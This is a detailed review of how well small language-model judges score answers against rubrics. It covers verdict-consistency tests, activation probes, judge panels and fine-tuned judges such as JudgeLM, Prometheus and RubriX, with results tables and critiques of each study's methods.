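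One-pass scoring does better when people gave a single overall score, the levels are well described and the judge is strong. Detailed descriptions appear to help more with overall scores than with scores for separate qualities. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models with either the full rubric or just the names of the qualities and the scale. For an overall essay score, the full rubric raised agreement with people for all five models, for example from a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. For separate qualities such as grammar and organization, it lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons.

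The same study reports much lower agreement on separate qualities (best kappas of 0.41 and 0.32) than on overall scores (0.60). The essays and scales were different, so this isn't a test of the two methods.

One-pass scoring works better on coarse scales than on fine ones. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 72B agreed well with experts on short science answers when there were two possible labels, and less well as the rubric became finer. One-pass scoring also beat splitting the answer into claims on two of three datasets in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026).

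The Alcalá judges ranked the answers about as well with levels they generated themselves as with general levels, so generated criteria offer little to a teacher who already has a sound general rubric and a reference answer. They are more useful when each question needs its own list of criteria and nobody has time to write one. A person still has to check the list for missing points and invented requirements, such as the source texts in RAND's essay rubric.

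## Where small general-purpose judges fail and where they hold up

All three judges in the Alcalá study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their errors may come as much from the models' size as from the scoring methods. Small judges are still attractive because they run on a single graphics card, so student work never has to leave the school and no company can change the model without the user's knowledge. But general-purpose models of this size fail in several ways, and a user can test for each.

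### Verdicts that don't follow the answer

If we replace an answer that meets a criterion with one that violates it, the verdict should change from pass to fail. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. They sampled 500 HealthBench conversations and one criterion for each. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge scored the two answers separately, which gave 493 usable pairs:

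| | Failed the violating answer | Passed the violating answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying answer | 186 | 107 |
| Failed the satisfying answer | 112 | 88 |

The verdict flipped correctly in 186 pairs (37.7%), flipped the wrong way in 88 (17.8%) and stayed the same in 219 (44.4%). (The paper's text gives 39.6% for unchanged verdicts, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The flip rate requires both verdicts to be right, so a judge guessing at random would score 25%, and one that got 80% of single verdicts right would score about 64%. From the counts in the table, Qwen passed 59% of the satisfying answers and failed 60% of the violating ones, a balanced accuracy of 60%. At that accuracy, the measured gap between two additive scores would be only about a fifth of the true gap.

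Some of these errors may come from Mistral, since a 7-billion-parameter model won't always write an answer that meets a medical criterion, and Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs only informally. They also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, so some verdicts would probably have changed on a second run with the same text.

Still, Qwen2.5-7B does badly on other tests of single criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 2,034 verdicts about real model answers, using labels that four strong judges agreed on. Balanced accuracy was 65% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 82%, ahead of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B (77%) and about level with Llama 3.3 70B (83%). The reversal results therefore come from a weak, older judge, and I expect newer models of the same size to do better.

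Larger judges have a milder form of the problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges of various sizes on answers edited to either preserve or change their meaning. They set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the edits that preserved meaning. With these cut-offs, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that changed meaning. Verdicts tended to change when an edit made a claim broader and to stay the same when it made a claim more certain.

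### Verdicts that don't follow the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. They used 1,000 conversations, with answers from Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One pass and one fail | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Fail both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Pass both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

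The paper counts everything except the first row as an error, which is too harsh because an answer can correctly fail both a criterion and its reversed version. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a dose meets neither "names the correct starting dose" nor "names a wrong starting dose". The paper doesn't report how many of the double fails were correct for this reason.

The bottom row is more worrying, even though its numbers are small. An answer should almost never meet both a criterion and its opposite, but the judge passed Gemma's answers on both 8 times and Llama's 31 times. If its two verdicts were unrelated, we'd expect about 7 and 29. The judge's verdicts on a criterion and its opposite therefore seem nearly unrelated, though faulty reversals by Mistral could also have contributed to these counts.

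A judge can also ignore a rubric's definitions of its scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbering of the score levels, so that low numbers mean good answers, then converts the scores back to the original scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same scores as before, apart from variation between runs. The reversal affected every judge tested to some degree, and GPT-4o mini had the largest discrepancy on three of the benchmarks. It seems wise to use high numbers for good answers.

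### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Bagaria and colleagues ran the reversals to follow up an earlier experiment, in which they trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. The main classifier was PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which of four models had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Even simple word counts did better than always predicting the more common verdict. Criteria that the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

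These results are less damaging than they look, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most medical answers will advise seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse, but few will give the exact dose for a second-line drug. A classifier could learn this from the wording of the criteria, so it could partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

A better test would be to train a second classifier on doctors' verdicts about the same answers. If the judge's verdicts were much easier to predict than the doctors', that would suggest the judge relies on the wording of the criterion. The study had no human verdicts, so it couldn't make this comparison. It also claims that the effect "is not a model capacity limitation", which an experiment with one 7-billion-parameter judge can't establish.

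### All-or-nothing verdicts

An additive rubric is pointless if the judge passes or fails all the criteria together. One test is to compare how many answers get mixed verdicts from the judge and from human graders. In the Alcalá study, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave mixed verdicts on only 2 of 110 answers.

A user without human verdicts can test a judge by changing the other criteria in the prompt and checking whether its verdict on a given criterion changes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* proposes adding, removing or reordering criteria, or mixing in irrelevant ones from other conversations. This detects any influence between criteria, including the all-or-nothing kind. On HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict on 73% of criteria whether it judged them alone or together, but all its verdicts matched in only 8% of conversations.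 For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 82% and 22%. Qwen3-32B did somewhat better on HealthBench, but it was less consistent than Qwen3-8B on science questions scored from 0 to 4 (72% against 77%).

There is little evidence that separate calls, the obvious remedy, help small judges. Pan and colleagues found that judging each criterion in its own call, with reasoning first, raised balanced accuracy from 70% to 77% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70% to 82% for GPT-4.1. Neither is a small judge, and the selection of cases favoured separate calls. To build the benchmark, Pan and colleagues had four judges score each whole list in a single call and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed, so the test leaves out most of the criteria that are easy to judge in a single call.

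Small judges may also fail to return a usable set of verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges compared two answers on five criteria in a single reply. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave a readable verdict about 74% of the time and Phi-4-mini 63%, while most of the larger judges did so at least 95% of the time. All three small judges had a lower macro-F1 than a program that always gave the most common human label (21.5 to 25.8, against 28.3). Unreadable replies don't fully explain these low scores, because even without them the best of the three would be right at most 43% of the time, while a program that always answered "tie" was right 48% of the time.

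### Explanations that contradict the verdict

An Alcalá judge called one answer correct in its explanation and then marked it incorrect. To measure how often this happens, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to compare each explanation with its verdict, without judging the code itself. GPT-4o labels the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear, and records whether a "no" came with a favourable explanation or a "yes" with an unfavourable one. The distinction matters because the first kind of contradiction suggests that the judge is failing work it had assessed as good.

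A teacher could use the same check and review by hand any score that its explanation contradicts, but this will miss many errors. *PRIMEAPE* reports that judges can write explanations that support their verdicts even when people disagree with those verdicts, so a consistent explanation is a poor reason to trust a score. Asking for explanations also didn't reliably bring the verdicts closer to human preferences.

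### Missing knowledge of the subject

A judge that lacks subject knowledge can misjudge a criterion even when it reads the criterion and the answer carefully. Scoring the same answers with and without reference material tests for this. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which concerns solar cell research, uses three conditions. The judge is given the correct answer and the permitted margin of error in the first, only retrieved passages in the second, and only the question and the answer being scored in the third. If accuracy is good in the first condition and poor in the third, the judge lacks knowledge, but if it is poor in all three, the errors have another cause.

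In Krumdick and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, did little better than chance when judging answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly, but much better once it saw a human reference answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a small model judged two of its own revisions of a faulty answer. Only the revision made with a user's feedback fixed the fault, and the model struggled to prefer it.

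### Small judges with a known solution

Small judges do much better when the correct answer is in the prompt, although this wasn't always so. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested how well judges could grade short trivia answers against a list of accepted answers, using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, to measure agreement. Human graders reached 0.96, and the best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, were in the high 0.80s. Mistral 7B reached 0.66 and Llama 3 8B 0.59. A program that only checked whether an accepted answer appeared in the text scored 0.64, so these small judges offered little or no improvement over text matching. Many judges also sometimes rejected answers that were identical to the reference.

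Newer models are far better at this. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the known solution and a model's answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". A program supplied the true labels for all 64,824 judgments. The judges either answered within 10 tokens or had up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of the judges.

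| Judge | Parameters | Quick verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.55 | 87.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.51 | 87.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.22 | 87.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.56 | 87.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 86.79 | 83.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.11 | 85.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.45 | 86.62 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.92 | 76.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 43.15 | 65.53 |

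In average accuracy, Phi-4-mini came within 1.4 points of a model almost four times its size. Accuracy varied widely between subjects, though. With quick verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B was 95.9% accurate on mathematics but only 58.7% on general reasoning. For Phi-4 and the better Qwen3 models, the gap was about 10 points. Reasoning before giving a verdict often improved accuracy on general questions. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. In mathematics, however, 8 of 13 judges did better with quick verdicts.

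The mathematics figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the answers were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models that wrote the answers got 95% and 82% right, so a judge that always replied "correct" would have been 89% accurate. Balanced accuracy or kappa would show how often the judges caught the wrong answers.

System prompts also swayed some judges. Asking for leniency lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, and asking for strictness lowered Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts hardly changed with any of six such prompts.

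Checking an answer against a known solution is a much narrower task than applying a rubric. The judge mostly decides whether two final answers match, and a program could do this well enough to supply the labels. Answers can meet a rubric criterion such as "explains why the treatment is safe in pregnancy" in many different wordings. The judge has to find the relevant passage, decide whether a partial explanation is enough, and perhaps know some pharmacology.

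A small judge that does well on one open-ended scoring task may not do well on another. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 ranked first among the judges on summaries but ninth on conversations. Its scores for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, but its scores for 80 conversations from MT-Bench had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, reached 0.57 on the same conversations. No person scored the conversations, so the MT-Bench results show only how closely small judges agree with large ones.

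### Three ways to get a verdict from the same model

A small model may detect whether an answer meets a criterion, but its reply may not reflect this. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of extracting a verdict on a single criterion.

The usual way is to let the model write its verdict and treat unreadable replies as invalid. Another is to look up the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next token and calculate

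margin = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The criterion counts as met if the margin is above zero. The last method is a probe, here a linear classifier that reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Only the classifier learns from labelled examples.

Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of four sizes on 300 science questions, each with two answers and 6 to 11 criteria. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The table gives macro-F1.

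| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe did better than the largest one with either of the other methods. On a second dataset of general questions, where every rubric had six criteria in a fixed format, the differences were much smaller for the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that dataset was 0.888 with written verdicts and 0.914 with a probe.

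The comparison favours the probe because it alone learned from GPT-4o's labels, and it could pick up GPT-4o's level of strictness along with anything else. The yes/no method used a fixed cut-off of zero, so a model that leaned towards "yes" would do badly even if its margins were higher for the criteria that were met. But training on labels doesn't seem to explain everything. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same labels, its written verdicts reached 0.708 on the science questions, still well below the probe's 0.835. (On the general questions, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts beat the probe.)

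A probe needs few labels. One trained on 50 questions, or roughly 750 verdicts, reached 0.767. The probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell to 0.741 on answers from two other model families, though the other two methods scored only 0.394 and 0.424 on them. To use a probe, a school would need an open-weight model and someone who can extract its activations. The probe also gives no explanation that a student could read.

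### Small judges as a training signal

Xie and colleagues mainly wanted a cheap judge for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge has to score every answer on every criterion, so its speed matters a great deal. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different judges, then had GPT-4o score the results against the science rubrics:

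| Judge used in training | Final rubric score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts spent 25.0 hours judging, 10.7 times as long as the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's 2.3 hours. Using the probe cut total training time only from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the other training steps took just as long.

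It's less clear that the probe produced a better model. GPT-4o supplied the probe's training labels and also gave the final scores, so the probe may have taught the model to write answers that GPT-4o in particular scores highly. In a blind comparison, people preferred the probe-trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases. That shows real improvement over the untrained model, but the comparison didn't include the model trained with written verdicts.

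Of the probes, the 8-billion-parameter one was the most accurate on fixed answers, but training with it produced the worst model, and at that size written verdicts did better than a probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave so many answers near-perfect scores that the scores barely distinguished the answers during training. If so, accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to choosing a judge for training.

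### How specific the criteria should be

Small judges seem to need criteria that leave them little to work out. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria that help a 1.7-billion-parameter judge separate better answers from worse ones. The model learned to include expected intermediate results in the criteria. For a problem about £1,000 invested at 5%, for example, a judge given "calculates the interest correctly" has to do the calculation itself, while a judge given "gives a balance of £1,050 after one year" only has to look for that number.

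Li and colleagues used these criteria and the small judge to train a model that averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria for the same judge. The gain is modest, and the approach shifts the difficulty from judging answers to writing criteria. If whoever writes the criteria miscalculates the balance, the judge will fail every correct answer. The criteria also agreed with expert rubrics on which answer was better in only 58% of HealthBench pairs, so criteria that suit a small judge may still miss much of what experts care about.

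Dhole and Agichtein found that criteria written by people for the particular question also helped Qwen judges of several sizes. With coarser criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, the judges often passed both the good and the bad answer, producing ties. The test favored specific criteria, though, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions. Telling a good answer from a slightly worse one would be harder.

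A rubric needs specific criteria even when it is split into separate qualities. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of AI research agents, found that judges consistently detected more faults when they examined one step or passage at a time instead of the whole record. Scoring qualities separately helped less reliably, and mostly when the judge was strong enough to apply them. This fits RAND's results, where smaller judges benefited from an expert's list of biology facts but not from a general essay rubric split into parts. A small judge probably does best with a short passage and a criterion specific about what to look for.

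### Panels of small judges

Combining several small judges costs little, but it rarely beats using the best one. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten three-judge panels from their five most accurate judges. The best panel reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone. Three judges with 89% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 97% by majority vote, so these judges must have made mostly the same mistakes. All five came from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, which probably made their errors more similar.

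More varied panels haven't done much better. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families. On one test of logical inference, the panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges together had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Adding the seven weaker judges lowered it to 45.7.

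*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, however, cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with human ratings more closely than one large judge did. Such a panel could still be useful to someone who has no human-scored answers and can't tell which judge is best. With even a modest set of human-scored answers, it is probably better to find the best judge and use it alone.

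Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise one another's verdicts over as many as five rounds. Every version of this debate was less accurate than its strongest judge alone, by 0.7 to 0.8 points when the three were copies of the same model and by at least 3.3 points when they were different models. Laddha and colleagues think that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade another to abandon a right verdict.

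## What fine-tuning adds to a judge and what it takes away

If a small model judges badly when prompted, its user can fine-tune it on examples of judgments. The fine-tuned model usually judges better than the original, but much of the improvement is limited to answers and rubrics like those in the training data.

### Where the training judgments come from

Two early families of open-weight judges, JudgeLM and Prometheus, were trained on GPT-4's output. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) paired up answers that 11 open models gave to 100,000 questions. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and gave reasons, at a cost of about $4,000. The researchers then trained Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce these scores and reasons.

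The training also taught the model to give two scores first and then its reasons. A user who needs only the scores can stop the model after them, which reduces the time to judge 5,000 pairs on one graphics card from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the questions before training and on none afterward.

Zhu and colleagues added three techniques to the training. One of them, swap augmentation, repeats a training pair with the answers and their scores in the opposite order, so that position carries no information. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model and 3,500 training examples, this raised the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only slightly, from 75.9% to 76.5%.

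Reference support adds a reference answer to the prompt and has GPT-4 judge the pair again using it. Reference drop then removes the reference from randomly chosen training examples, so the judge learns to work with or without one. The table gives agreement with GPT-4, in percent.

| References in training | Tested without a reference | Tested with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.9 | 73.1 |
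| Always | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| Randomly dropped | 76.9 | 80.4 |

A reference answer usually helps a prompted judge, but here it made the judge that had never seen one slightly worse.

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to apply rubrics by writing feedback and then a score. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics and used GPT-4 to expand them to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, and for each instruction it wrote a reference answer and five other answers, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5. Each label is therefore the score GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answer, rather than a grade it gave to an existing answer.

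Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, added pairwise judging. They trained one copy of a model on scores and another on pairs, then merged the two sets of weights. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average:

merged weights = α × (scoring weights) + (1 − α) × (pairwise weights)

Mixtral 8x7B's scores had an average correlation with GPT-4's of 0.541 across three benchmarks when the model was only prompted, and 0.625 after it was trained on scores. Training a single model on both tasks gave 0.595, and merging gave 0.670.

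### What the judge inherits

Training a judge to match a teacher model's scores rewards agreement whether or not those scores are right, so the judge also picks up the teacher's leniency and tastes. Agreement with the teacher is therefore poor evidence that the judge's scores are valid. The largest JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on about 90% of pairs, but an exact copy of GPT-4 would have agreed on 100%, including the pairs GPT-4 got wrong. Zhu and colleagues note that JudgeLM's figure exceeds the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, though the two figures come from different answers.

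Human labels are a better test. On the test set of PandaLM, another fine-tuned judge, the largest JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs, compared with a previously published 66.5% for GPT-4. However, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.8% for a later GPT-4 on the same test. JudgeLM's lead over GPT-4, whose judgments it was trained on, may therefore only reflect the GPT-4 version or the prompt.

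A judge can also be limited to the scale it was trained on. Prometheus 2 gives a score from 1 to 5 or picks one of two answers, and Kim and colleagues list 10-point scales and checklists among the formats it doesn't cover. The mismatch in scales may have contributed to Prometheus's large errors at RAND, where essays were scored from 1 to 6. Additive scoring is based on checklists, so a user who wants a verdict on each criterion would be asking the judge for something it wasn't trained to do.

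The context window comes from the base model, and JudgeLM's was too short for a third of the Alcalá answers.

### Away from the training data

Huang and colleagues ran four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained only to compare answers, Prometheus only to score them, and Auto-J to do both. Prometheus chose between answers by scoring each one. The table's first three columns give the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and the last gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels on Prometheus's test set for new rubrics.

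| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.743 |

Fine-tuned judges' performance dropped most when the task changed. The two judges trained only to compare pairs of answers had correlations below 0.4 when they scored single answers, and Prometheus was weak at choosing between answers. Auto-J's performance dropped less, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, so training on more than one format seems to help.

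The experiment on specific criteria is more worrying for rubric scoring, because telling Auto-J and Prometheus what to look for made practically no difference. Huang and colleagues asked both judges whether answers contained factual errors, then repeated the test with each judge's ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention factual errors. On questions and answers, Auto-J scored 58.3% with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the ordinary one, while Prometheus scored 47.9% and 48.9%. GPT-4 scored 72.5%.

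The paper does not discuss one exception. On a safety benchmark, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so that judge could still follow instructions to some extent. GPT-4 scored much higher, at 98.8%.

The fine-tuned judges also often preferred wrong answers that read better or were longer. In LLMBar's four adversarial sets, which pair such an answer with a correct one, the fine-tuned judges chose the correct answer in 17–47% of pairs, compared with 64–77% for GPT-4.

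Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge, on the same data. It reached 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, against JudgeLM's 82.4%, and a correlation of 0.813 on the Prometheus test. This shows that a model can do well on these test sets without the general abilities that would help it with an unfamiliar rubric, though it doesn't establish how the larger judges produce their verdicts.

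### Beating the base model and matching a stronger one

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one incorrect. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A correct choice in one order and a tie in the other counted as correct, but two ties or two contradictory choices counted as an error.

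| Judge | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 13.1 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 25.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 35.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 36.6 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 40.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 52.3 |
| Skywork 70B | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.3 |
| o3-mini (high), prompted | 80.9 |

A judge that flipped a coin for each order of the two answers would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, so the 50% baseline that Tan and colleagues use is too high for their scoring rule. They describe every fine-tuned judge except the Skywork models as well below 50%. Of those judges, JudgeLM 7B was at the 25% chance level, PandaLM was below it and the others were above it. PandaLM called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and JudgeLM 7B was inconsistent on 60% of pairs. Both also received shortened answers, because the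 originals didn't fit in 2,048 tokens.

The Skywork judges are Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned for judging, and they beat the same models without that fine-tuning by 12.57 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.14 at 70 billion. Some of this gain may come from the format, since the prompted models could declare a tie and the Skywork judges couldn't. Format explains much more of Prometheus 2's advantage over an earlier version of its Mistral base model, which scored about 7%. The earlier Mistral model chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts with one prompt, and declared a tie in 618 with another.

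These gains matter to someone who has to use a particular model, perhaps because student work can't leave the school. But someone free to choose any judge has to compare the fine-tuned one with the best general model available. In that comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Skywork judge scored 23 points below o3-mini and about the same as GPT-4o (56.6%), which was at a disadvantage because it was judging its own answers.

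The results are similar when judges are compared with human scorers. On FLASK, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.545 with human scores, up from 0.377 for its base model but below GPT-4's 0.679.

### Judges trained to reason first

JudgeLM and Prometheus learned by imitating finished judgments. Newer judges often learn by reinforcement, where the model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for reaching the right verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters this way on 22,000 pairs of answers that needed no human labels. For mathematics problems, the worse answer in each pair was one with a wrong result. For ordinary requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that plausible reply became the worse answer to the original request.

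In one version of the reward, the judge earned a point only if it picked the better answer in both orders. The trained models learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and check each response against it.

| Judge | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 32.3 | 56.4 |
| J1 8B | 42.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 48.6 | 65.9 |
| J1 70B | 60.0 | 66.3 |
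| o1-mini, prompted | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 68.9 | 68.0 |

The larger judge gained 11.4 points at spotting the correct answer but only 0.4 at predicting which answer people preferred. That fits the training data, where the worse answer always had a definite fault. The smaller judge's gain on JudgeBench also depends on the prompt it is compared with, because a better prompt helped nearly as much as the training. Tan and colleagues got 40.9% from the same Llama without the fine-tuning, using a prompt that told it to answer the question itself before judging, though their rule for ties was slightly more forgiving.

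Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. Its reward depended only on whether the better answer got the higher score, so scores of 9 and 8 received the same reward as 9 and 2. The judge was not trained to match teachers' scores, so anyone using it for marks would have to calibrate it on human-scored answers.

### RubriX: matching an answer to level descriptions

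Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, took a different approach with a judge that generates no text. Like the probe judges, it works from a model's internal activations. An adapted Qwen3-8B turns the question, answer and criterion into one vector, and each level description into another. The judge then measures how closely the answer's vector x points in the same direction as each level's vector:

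score of level k = 100 × cosine(x, level k)

The formula that G-Eval uses then turns these scores into a probability for each level.

If three levels have cosines of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.63, their scores are 62, 64 and 63, and their probabilities are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Training raises the probability of the correct level and penalizes wrong guesses more the further they are from it. If the correct level is 4, choosing 1 brings a larger penalty than choosing 3.

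The level vectors don't depend on the answer, so the system can compute them once and reuse them. A judgment then takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is. A prompted Qwen3-8B takes 32 milliseconds when each of five levels has 10 tokens and 516 when each has 3,000. The saving is small for a typical short rubric, and if every question has its own rubric, the system has to compute new level vectors for each one.

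Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained the judge RubriX on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria, then tested it on 6,749 judgments whose criteria and level descriptions did not appear in training. RubriX chose the exact level on 75.4% of these. Jev, a hosted general judge from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option, did so on 57.1%, and the prompted Qwen3-8B on 49.8%.

About three-quarters of the held-out judgments (4,999) come from the data GPT-4 wrote for Prometheus, so the 18.3-point lead over Jev is weaker evidence than it seems that RubriX can apply new rubrics. On that kind of data, GPT-4's own grades correlated with the labels at only about 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the fine-tuned Prometheus. A judge can evidently learn patterns in this dataset that a much stronger general model doesn't follow. Paramasivam and Rajkumar themselves describe the result as generalization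 to new criteria "of a familiar kind".

Jev was the most accurate judge on six of the eight sets of human labels. RubriX trailed it by 1.7 to 5.2 points on four of those six, by 11.6 on news summaries and by 14.1 on a checklist for legal answers. The prompted Qwen3-8B, the model RubriX is built on, was the most accurate judge on the other two sets. The next table shows how well each judge ranked answers, measured by average rank correlation with human scores.

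| Benchmark | RubriX | Jev | Qwen3-8B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.483 | 0.541 | 0.428 |
| QAGS (factual support) | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| ELLIPSE (learner essays) | 0.515 | 0.601 | 0.485 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.273 |
| BiGGen (a rubric for each question) | 0.434 | 0.526 | 0.527 |
| JudgmentBench (legal answers) | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.002 |

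Fine-tuning improved on the base model in five of the six rows, though only slightly on QAGS. The exception is BiGGen, where every question has its own rubric and reading the rubric presumably matters most.

This may be because RubriX encodes the answer and each level description separately, which Paramasivam and Rajkumar acknowledge limits its ability to check specific facts. If the top level requires a dose of 5 mg and an answer gives 50 mg, the two texts could easily have similar vectors because they are about the same thing.

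### When fine-tuning is worth it

Fine-tuning makes most sense when the same rubric will be used for a long time, people have already marked many answers with it, and cost or privacy rules out a stronger model. The small model fine-tuned on a college chemistry exam fits this description, and it graded the exam more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash. A judge trained on human marks also avoids copying another model's preferences.

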